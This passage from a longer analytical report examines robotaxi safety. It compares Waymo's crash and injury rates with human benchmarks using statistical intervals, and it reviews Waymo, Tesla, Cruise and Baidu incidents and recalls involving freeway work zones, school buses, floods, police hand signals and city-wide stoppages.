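| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
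| With a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | −84% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 57 | 11 | −81% |
| Secondary crash | 46 | 19 | −59% |
| Front-to-rear | 139 | 73 | −48% |

The smallest gain is in front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, but the interval for that figure extends from 65% less often to 3% more often.

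Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision, are also hard for a careful car to avoid. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, the data do not establish a reduction in secondary crashes (17 observed, 25 expected) or head-on crashes (8 observed, 11 expected).

Teoh and colleagues found three police-reportable crashes between a Waymo and a cyclist, a rate 19% above the human rate. The interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate, so the sample could not rule out either a large improvement or a serious weakness. Waymo's later count of nine injury crashes with cyclists, against 56 expected, is much stronger evidence of an improvement.

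*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026), an outside review, explains why most of the remaining crashes are hard to prevent. It covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 at a stop sign or traffic light. In 12 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was mostly by being too cautious, such as stopping in a bad place. Abrupt or unexpected stops could cause some of the rear-end crashes, although Waymos don't seem to be rear-ended more often per mile than human drivers.

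These rates depend on mileage, which few operators publish. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead compared the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files federal reports. It shows which crash types make up a larger or smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, but not whether those cars crash less. A fleet with half as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix.

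Jang used a language model to sort the written descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covered 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, of which up to 576 had no driver on board. The share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human-driven crashes, depending on which incidents counted as reportable. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

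The result for single-vehicle crashes is the more reliable of the two, because the language model tended to put too many driverless crashes in that category. Jang could not directly check the classification of turning crashes. Waymo's cars account for 79% of the incidents without a driver on board, so the study provides little evidence about how a smaller company's fleet would perform.

### Expected and observed serious injuries

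Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles by March 2026. At the benchmark rate of 0.23 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 51 crashes causing death or serious injury over that distance. Waymo reports 47 fewer, which leaves three after allowing for rounding. The rates by city imply that two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

An exact Poisson interval shows how far luck could have affected a count of three. The upper limit, U, is the expected number at which three or fewer crashes would have a 2.5% chance:

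e^(−U)(1 + U + U²/2 + U³/6) = 0.025, so U ≈ 8.77

The lower limit, L, is the expected number at which three or more crashes would have the same chance:

1 − e^(−L)(1 + L + L²/2) = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.62

Dividing by 220.6 gives a true rate between 0.003 and 0.040 per million miles, which is 83% to 99% below the benchmark. If Waymo's cars had the human rate, the chance of three or fewer such crashes would be about two in a billion billion. Luck therefore can't explain the gap, and any large error would have to be in the counts or the benchmark.

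The benchmark and the count of three could both be off by a fair amount without changing the conclusion. If the right benchmark were half as high, human drivers would have had about 25 such crashes, and even the upper limit of 8.77 would be 65% lower. The count may also be too low, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. Five more serious crashes would bring the total to eight, and even the upper limit for that count would be at least 69% below the original benchmark.

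In the edition covering data through June, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which implies that about 58 were expected and still only three were observed. The benchmark rate had fallen from 0.23 to 0.21 per million miles, probably because the service had spread into areas where people crash less often.

Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports no serious crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

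### Fatal crashes

The IIHS study provides a suitable benchmark for fatal crashes. In the areas it covers, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts every vehicle involved, regardless of who died or who was at fault. Waymo's crashes must be counted the same way, including those in which its car was stationary. At this rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

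Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a Level 4 car in the federal files from July 2021 to December 2024. At least three have involved a driverless Waymo since then:

- San Francisco, January 2025. A speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light, striking six vehicles and killing a passenger in one of them, according to OODA Loop's *While Waymo not blamed in multi-car wreck, it’s the first fatal collision*. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724* gives the Waymo's speed as zero. It was empty, and a company spokesperson told NBC Bay Area that another vehicle had hit it from behind.
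- Tempe, Arizona, September 2025. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713* describes a fatal collision with a motorcycle at 1:21 in the morning. The Waymo was travelling at 8 miles per hour, slowing for a right turn into a car park while a pedestrian crossed the entrance.
- Dallas, August 2026. A car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

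The Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas in Waymo's statistics. That leaves at least two fatal crashes within the 271.3 million miles. There could be others, since companies file several versions of many reports and a victim may die after the first version is filed.

The difference between two crashes and the six expected could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.22, which includes six. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. The benchmark is also less certain than that calculation assumes, because it includes surface roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, where none of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened. The human death rate may be lower on the slower streets that Waymo mostly uses, which would weaken the evidence of an improvement.

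With two fatal crashes, the fleet would need about 328 million miles before the interval excluded the benchmark. At just over four million miles a week, it would reach that distance around 14 weeks after the end of June. A third fatal crash in the same areas would raise the distance to nearly 400 million miles. These distances are far below the billions of miles in the RAND report because they would establish only that the fleet's rate is below the human rate, not by how much.

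Analysts shouldn't assume that the 95% drop in serious injuries also applies to deaths. Waymo's three serious crashes probably include both fatal ones, since the cities match. Among human drivers, the two benchmarks suggest that about one in ten crashes with a serious injury or worse is fatal. Three crashes are too few to show that Waymo's serious crashes are deadlier than human drivers'.

An analyst who leaves out crashes in which the Waymo was a bystander would also have to remove human drivers who were bystanders from the 4,895. That isn't easy, because police databases don't record fault consistently.

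### Criticisms of the comparison

The most favourable figures about Waymo come from Waymo itself, which also employs many of the researchers who developed the methods. The company replies that the methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the identification numbers of the federal reports it counts. The IIHS study is a better answer, because its researchers classified the crashes themselves and still found a large reduction. They were not fully independent, though, because they took the mileage from Waymo, relied on the companies' own descriptions, and had earlier helped Waymo staff write a checklist for studies of this kind.

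The precision of a comparison between driverless and human crash rates depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group. Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes carry a typical random error of about 1/√64, or 12.5%, while the 900,509 human crashes carry about 0.1%, so more human miles would barely change the uncertainty. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that Waymo's 50 million miles are too small a sample to compare with 222 billion human ones. This objection applies mainly to rare outcomes such as deaths and to cities where the cars have driven little. Austin, for example, contributed only two crashes to the IIHS study, which put Waymo's rate there 3% above the human one.

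Critics also question the use of the average human driver as the benchmark. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues write that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change the present level of danger. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so analysts can't calculate their crash rate. The Swiss Re study partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with people in the newest cars, which often brake automatically in an emergency. Waymo's rate was 86% lower for property claims and 90% lower for injury claims, only slightly smaller reductions than those against all drivers.

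Empty cars improve Waymo's injury figures because there are fewer people to hurt, and nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. A known or possible injury occurred in 6 of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo and 15 of the 33 with an occupied one. If every Waymo had been occupied and injuries had been as frequent as in the occupied group, about 39% more crashes would have involved injuries. The same adjustment would lower the 82% reduction in Waymo's own figures to about 75%, and also removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower it to 63%. This calculation is rough, because trips with passengers differ from empty ones in route and time of day. In Jang's wider comparison, occupancy accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone was hurt.

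The published comparison applies only to surface streets. Excluding freeways from the human data was fair because driverless Waymos stayed off them throughout the IIHS period. But the 82% and 95% reductions provide no evidence about freeway driving, where the company has since had repeated failures. Freeways and interstates accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data.

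A less familiar limitation is that the comparison excludes crashes in which the Waymo makes no contact. Police databases leave out vehicles that made no contact, so Waymo does too. Understanding AI describes an October 2025 crash in which a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane and an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Such a crash would not count in the comparison even if it happened on a surface street. If driverless cars stop in awkward places more often than people do, the official rates understate the harm these cars cause.

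Finally, the totals combine many software versions, so Koopman's objection to counting miles from old versions applies here too. In Jang's insurance model, based on 648 crashes over 116 million miles, an estimate for any one city should give that city's own record a weight of only 12% to 46% and take the rest from the wider fleet. Individual software versions have even less data than individual cities.

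Recent results offer some reassurance. The difference between Waymo's March and June editions is roughly 30 injury crashes over the latest 50.7 million miles, against about 160 expected, so the favourable average is not due to old versions. In the IIHS study, Waymo's police-reportable rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But a dangerous fault in last week's release would hardly affect a quarterly total, and its miles would soon be a small part of a much larger total.

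### Tesla, Cruise and the Chinese operators

Tesla has published much less. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article written with AI and edited by staff, reports that Tesla claims no injuries over 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. The federal file for automated driving systems contains 43 reports about its robotaxis, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mile per hour.

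Dividing 43 by 3.11 would not give a valid crash rate, because the reports include cars with a safety monitor on board but the mileage excludes the miles those cars drove. To include the monitored crashes, analysts would also need the monitored miles and would have to allow for crashes that the monitors prevented.

The claim of no injuries is more useful. Over 3.11 million miles, human drivers in Austin would have about four injury crashes at the IIHS rate, and about ten at Waymo's weighted benchmark for the city. At either rate, a record of zero would be unlikely by chance. But Tesla's cars mostly keep to slow streets and car parks, so neither rate may fit, and no outside study has checked the count as IIHS did for Waymo. A record of no serious injuries would be unsurprising, because the benchmark predicts only about half a serious-injury crash over this distance.

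Tesla also tests cars with a driver at the wheel, and crashes in those tests go in a different federal file. Four of its Cybercabs crashed in such tests in September 2026, one of them at 53 miles per hour, and two of the crashes caused minor injuries. These crashes don't count toward the driverless crash rate, but they show that Tesla is testing at speeds its driverless service has rarely reached.

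Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, shows why Waymo's results may not carry over to other operators. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, 38 of them in 2023, but had no mileage data, so they could not calculate a crash rate. T-bone crashes, in which one vehicle hits the side of another, made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's. Much of that difference could come from where the cars drove, since 78% of Cruise's crashes and only 39% of Waymo's happened in San Francisco.

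The Chinese operators' quarterly results don't support a similar comparison. That would need driverless mileage reported separately, complete crash reports and a benchmark for the same streets.

### Re-running fatal crashes

Because driverless cars have had so few fatal crashes, Waymo has also used fatal crashes of human-driven cars. Reconstruction specialists use police files to work out how each vehicle moved before the crash. Engineers then replace one of the human drivers with the ADS in a simulation and see whether the crash still happens.

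Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in and around Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and simulated how Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) would have driven in them. They ran 91 simulations, because in some crashes the ADS could take the place of either driver. In 52 simulations it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and no crash occurred. In the other 39 it had to respond to a conflict someone else had started. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. The remaining three did not change, because another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

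The perfect score in the first group is weak evidence that the car can handle an emergency. Many people start fatal crashes by speeding, running a red light or driving drunk, and a car programmed to obey the speed limit and stop at red lights never enters those conflicts. The second group is a better test of how the car responds to danger.

An attentive person might also have avoided many of these crashes. Waymo therefore built NIEON, a reference model of a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The simulated driver reacts after a delay that depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent. No real person always drives this way, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average human driver.

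In a 2022 follow-up study, Scanlon and colleagues tested both drivers on the same 16 reconstructed conflicts, all started by another road user. The ADS prevented 12 of the crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The researchers also estimated that the ADS reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. The two-crash difference is slight evidence that the ADS is better than an ideally attentive driver. The study more strongly supports the view that constant attention alone would prevent many deaths.

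These results apply to the software of that time. The method also has weaknesses that newer software would not remove. Police files seldom contain enough detail to recreate what every sensor would have detected, so a reconstruction is better for testing the planner than the perception software. The other road users also follow their recorded paths, at least until the conflict, although a real driver might have behaved differently around a driverless car.

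The main limit is in how investigators choose the cases. They start from crashes that human drivers had, so the sample contains no situation that people handle easily and an ADS gets wrong. If h is the human rate of fatal crashes, a the share of those crashes that the ADS would avoid, and x the rate of fatal crashes that only an ADS would cause, the total rate for the ADS is

h(1 − a) + x

Reconstructed crashes can be used to estimate the share of human drivers' crashes that an ADS would avoid, but not the rate of new crashes it would have that human drivers wouldn't. Suppose human drivers have 2.2 crashes per 100 million miles and the ADS avoids 90% of them. If it has no new crashes, its rate is 0.22, a reduction of 90%. If it has 0.5 new crashes per 100 million miles, its rate is 0.72 and the reduction is only 67%. If it has 2, its rate is 2.22, slightly higher than the human rate, even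 though its score on the reconstructed crashes hasn't changed.

Fleet statistics include x but don't separate it from the rest, and there are too few deaths to estimate even the total precisely. Engineers have to look for these crashes in the ADS's own failures, such as driving into closed freeway lanes or past stopped school buses.

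## Incident reports and recalls

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must send NHTSA a Part 573 report describing the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy. Because a driverless taxi operator owns its whole fleet, it usually responds by installing new software remotely or keeping the cars off the roads where the fault matters, often before it files the report. The cars seldom go to a garage. A recall of 4,000 robotaxis therefore means that 4,000 cars share a fault, and many of them may be carrying passengers on the day it is announced.

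Part 573 reports include failures in which nobody was hurt, but they are still the manufacturer's own account, which NHTSA publishes.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one case in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into pre-planned work zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

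Cars were back on at least some freeways by 18 May, when seven of them drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the report, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, because a planner that treats a merging lorry as much more dangerous than a row of cones can choose the gap between two cones even when the perception software has identified every cone.

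The account of Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, fits that explanation. He told The Washington Times (2026) that the car began to behave erratically as it approached a lane merge. He told CBS News that it sped up despite construction signs, lights and police ahead, and eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. A frightened passenger's memory is less reliable than the car's log, but it is unclear from the report which of the two faults affected which car.

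Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 cars, all with the fifth-generation ADS and able to drive on freeways without a driver. The new software recognised freeway work zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none of the 13 entries caused a collision or an injury.

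Accounts differ on when the cars returned to freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts their return in July. The version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June describes the remedy as future work. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

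Waymo added freeway rides in Austin in September, and in October its cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the second recall report, 26E086, which lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two events, which KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. In the second, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The car briefly used the shoulder, according to Rivers. Potter describes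 footage of an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, but the order became public only on 17 November. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the failures had recurred after the corrective actions taken following May's incidents. The ban stays in place until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

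The three incidents on 9 November are the hardest for Waymo to explain. In April and May, its committee met within a day of a cluster of entries and then restricted freeway driving. In November, some cars were still on freeways four days after the Burlingame incident, and Waymo halted freeway rides nationally only after the state acted.

According to Potter, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept after 24 reported incidents and two rounds of repairs. It is less clear whether the June update helped. The spring and autumn incidents spanned similar periods, 38 and 40 days, but by autumn Waymo had more cars and served more freeways, so the rate per freeway mile may have dropped. However, the cars were off some freeways for part of the spring period, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many freeway miles they drove in either period.

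Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 cars with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a software remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then set off again before the bus turned off its lights or folded in the arm. The report also mentions features designed to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles. These features seem to have overridden the rule to wait for the school bus.

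The recall covered 3,067 vehicles running software older than the release of 5 November 2025, according to *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a copy of NHTSA's summary. Waymo kept the cars in service and said in ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* that all of them had the update by 17 November, three weeks before NHTSA received the recall report.

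The school district in Austin, Texas, doubted that the update had worked. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district counted five violations after Waymo had assured it that new software would solve the problem, and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses were loading and unloading. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes the letter's description of one violation, in which a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have happened before the cars involved received the update.

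That explanation cannot account for the later violations. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering nearly 3,000 cars to investigate whether the remedy had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The recall may have defined the fault too narrowly. In an information request for its original investigation, NHTSA asked about cars that passed a bus while it was preparing to load, loading or finishing, or at any time while its stop arm was out. Waymo's report covers only cars that stopped or were stopping and then set off too soon. A car that never recognised the bus would also break the law, and repairing the restarting rule would not prevent that. If most of the later violations are of that kind, the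 update may have worked as Waymo described and still left children in danger, but if most are early restarts, it did not fix the defect Waymo reported.

### Flooded roads

The main problem in Waymo's flood recall of May 2026 was the planner's response to water, not the sensors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads a car may slow but not stop after it detects a lane that could be too deeply flooded to cross. The perception software had therefore detected the water, but the planner only slowed the car, which would be sensible for a shallow puddle.

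Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation systems because a car failed to stop for water on a high-speed road. According to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, Waymo had finished an interim remedy by 20 April. The company tightened its weather limits and updated the cars' maps while it worked on a lasting repair.

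Both measures keep cars away from deep water, but they do not make the planner stop for it. They work only if the operator knows in time which roads are flooding. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. The weather limits may have been too loose, or the water may have risen before they took effect. Some of those streets may have had lower speeds than the roads in the recall, in which case the fault affected more kinds of road than the report described.

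### A police officer's hand signals

A crash on 8 May 2026 led to the second recall of 19 November, 26E087, which also covers 4,488 cars. The fullest account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* from AutoSpies, a minor car-news site, and the Reuters report agrees with its outline. Officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and a Waymo stopped when one of them signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

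The car correctly interpreted the officer's signal, which engineers might have expected to be the hard part, but it treated the order as over once the officer was out of sight. A driver who loses sight of an officer behind a bus assumes that the officer is still there and still wants traffic to wait. The software has to store the instruction as part of its picture of the scene and keep it until there is evidence that it has ended. It also needs a rule for when to proceed without that evidence, or it will wait indefinitely after the officer has left.

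Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash and about two weeks before the recall. No repeat had been reported by the end of November, but this is little reassurance because the fault had caused only one known crash and the whole fleet had been running the update for less than four weeks.

### Stoppages across a city

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo later said that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that some had also sent requests for remote staff to confirm what the cars had detected. So many requests arrived at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service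 that evening.

Requesting confirmation is a cautious choice for one car at one broken light, but it became a hazard because the power failure made many cars do so at once. Waymo responded with an update that gives the cars information about regional power failures, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. None of the recalls described above covers this behaviour. CBS News also lists traffic disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, which suggests that crowds and closures can overwhelm the service even when the lights are working.

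A larger stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic, some with passengers inside. The city's police gave a system malfunction as the preliminary cause. This could mean a fault in the cars' software, in the network or in a remote service that all the cars depend on, and each would need a different repair.

### Two crashes with pedestrians

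One of the most consequential incidents in the industry's history happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Any driver would have had difficulty avoiding the first impact, but the software caused the dragging. It misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling out of traffic would have been reasonable, and did not detect that a person was under the car. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere. In November, it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash. The change was never tested in driverless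 service, which had not resumed when General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver. The chance of at least one such crash over that distance was 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower rate. The estimate is therefore plausible at the higher rate, but the crash would have been rather unlikely at the lower one.

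The crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 was less serious but is harder to judge. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, and a Waymo car hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before contact, and that an attentive human driver in its model would have hit the child at about 14.

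That comparison starts when the child appears, so it assumes that 17 miles per hour was an acceptable speed at that place and time. A car that starts braking at speed v, with deceleration a, reaches a child at distance d at a speed of √(v² − 2ad). Since the car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour, 2ad equals 17² − 6², or 253. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at 15.9 miles per hour would have stopped just short of the child. An approach about 1 mile per hour slower might therefore have prevented the contact, though the calculation is rough because a slower car would have arrived later, when the child would have been somewhere else.

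Waymo may be right that its car braked better than a person would have, but the car may also have approached too fast for a street with a school, children and double-parked cars. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, have opened investigations. To establish a software defect, investigators would have to show that the planner failed to respond to visible reasons to slow down, because a child running out is not itself evidence of a defect in the way that a missed row of cones is.

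### Repairs that did not hold

Waymo has put at least five remedies in place for the faults in its recent recalls:

| Fault | Remedy and date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed ramp closures | Operational changes after 20 April 2026 | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
| Entering freeway work zones | Software, complete by 29 June 2026 | 11 incidents from 1 October to 9 November |
| Passing school buses | Software, complete by 17 November 2025 | Most of the violations NHTSA is investigating |
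| Not stopping for floods | Weather limits and maps, complete by 20 April 2026 | Service pauses in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Forgetting an officer's signal | Software, complete by 6 November 2026 | No repeat reported by 30 November |

One explanation is that engineers fix only the form of the fault they have seen. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at ramps, in the Bay Area they drove between cones, and on Interstate 280 moving police cars had closed the road. To a human driver, all three mean that the road ahead is closed, but the perception software has to recognise very different things in each case. This supports Koopman's argument that ordinary objects combine into endlessly many unusual situations. It also makes it hard to say when a hazard is "known", since Waymo knew about closed lanes in April and was still meeting new versions in November.

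Some repairs can also create new hazards if engineers take them too far. The June update gave work zones more weight against other hazards. With too much weight, a car would brake hard or swerve for a single stray cone on a freeway, where a sudden stop can kill someone. Engineers have to find a setting that avoids both this error and the original one, but the few entries they have recorded are of little help in finding it.

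Outsiders seldom get to test a repair before the cars return to the road. ABC7 News quotes Ahmed Banafa, a technology analyst at San Jose State University, who asked whether Waymo would let a third party check the school-bus update. After that recall and the first one over freeway work zones, later violations on public roads showed that the remedies had fallen short. An operating restriction is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether a driverless car is on a freeway. The DMV's order requires evidence before the cars return, whereas evidence usually comes afterward.

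### Several cars making the same mistake

The freeway incidents came in groups. Five cars entered work zones in Phoenix on 19 April and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. Three entered the closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and the second recall report lists three more incidents on 9 November. If that report counts each car separately, these four days account for 18 of the 24 incidents.

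This kind of grouping is to be expected when cars run identical software. After one Waymo misreads a row of cones, the next approaches them with the same software and usually in similar light, whereas another human driver may well read them correctly. In an earlier example, from December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same truck. Waymo recalled 444 cars over a fault in how the software predicted the truck's movement.

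The connection between the cars could also limit how many make the same mistake. A car that enters a closed lane could report it, and the operator could route the rest of the fleet away within minutes. That requires the first car, or someone watching it, to recognise the mistake. The seven entries on 18 May suggest that no warning arrived in time, although the cars may have entered almost together. Waymo's remedy in June included recognising a closed lane after entering it, which is sensible because it helps even when the car has missed the cones.

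### Failures that crash statistics miss

No one was hurt in any of the 24 freeway incidents, so none of them raised Waymo's injury rate. Illegally passing a school bus doesn't raise it either, unless the car hits a child. Waymo answered the Austin complaints partly by saying that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is correct, it cannot show how the cars behave around school buses, because those encounters are a tiny part of their driving.

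Crash reports can make a car that stops for a school bus look less safe than one that drives past it. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a federal report about a Waymo in Orlando, Florida, in February 2026. The Waymo had stopped for a school bus while turning right and was then in a collision with another car that caused property damage but no reported injury. Federal crash files include this collision but leave out cases where a car drives past a school bus without hitting anything.

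Failures that do not cause a collision are still evidence of danger. A car that drives into a work zone at speed passes close to people on foot who have no reason to expect it, and whether it hits one of them depends largely on where they are standing. But the risk varies between incidents, and a simple count of work zone entries hides this. A car that enters an empty closed lane at low speed may be little more than a nuisance, yet it counts the same as one that passes a road crew at 60 miles per hour.

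### What the cases cannot show

The recall reports do not give the number of lane closures that Waymo's cars met and handled correctly, so they cannot be used to calculate how often the cars enter closed lanes. Unusually, Waymo's statement about the San Francisco blackout includes such a figure, the 7,000 dark signals its cars crossed. Incidents can increase simply because the fleet is growing. According to the Los Angeles Times, accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

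Publicity is uneven too. The Austin school district could document violations because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. A district without such cameras might have had just as many violations without knowing it. News of the Interstate 280 incident spread because somebody filmed it. By contrast, the crash behind the hand-signal recall attracted little notice until the filing six months later. Regulators' attention also follows prominence to some extent. According to the Los Angeles Times, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, long before the fleet could have built up a record.

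A company with many published recalls may have worse software than its rivals, operate more cars, or be more willing to report. Waymo appears most often in this section mainly because it has by far the most driverless cars on American roads and because American filings are public. The cases are not a sound basis for ranking companies, and they provide little information about the large Chinese fleets.

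Even the public filings depend on what companies choose to write. The Orlando report blanks out the day and the street names, so an outsider cannot easily match it with a police report or a video. The June recall report joins two different causes with "and/or". Much more seriously, Cruise's first report to NHTSA about the October 2023 crash did not mention that its car had dragged the woman. Investigators learned of the dragging only because there was video of it. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case in 2024, admitted to filing a false report.

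## How fleet size changes the frequency and consequences of failures

A fault that causes one failure in 50 million miles would hardly concern a private owner, who would have to drive 12,000 miles a year for some 4,000 years to expect one. A fleet operator multiplies the same rate by far more miles:

expected failures = vehicles × miles per vehicle × failure rate per mile

Suppose 4,000 cars each drive 1,000 miles a week. Together they cover 4 million miles, about as many as Waymo's fleet drove each week in 2026. At this illustrative failure rate, they would have one failure about every 12 weeks. A fleet ten times as large would have one about every nine days, even though each car is just as safe.

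The formula holds only if the added cars drive in the same conditions as the existing ones. Operators often grow by entering new cities, which can change the failure rate. Jang's insurance model accounts for this by letting each software version perform differently in each city. Software trained mainly on Phoenix streets, for example, might do worse at San Francisco's denser junctions. An operator that doubles its fleet by moving into a harder city could therefore more than double its failures.

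### Rising crash counts and falling crash rates

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The article also gives Waymo's crash rate as about 57 per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026, but does not specify the area those rates cover.

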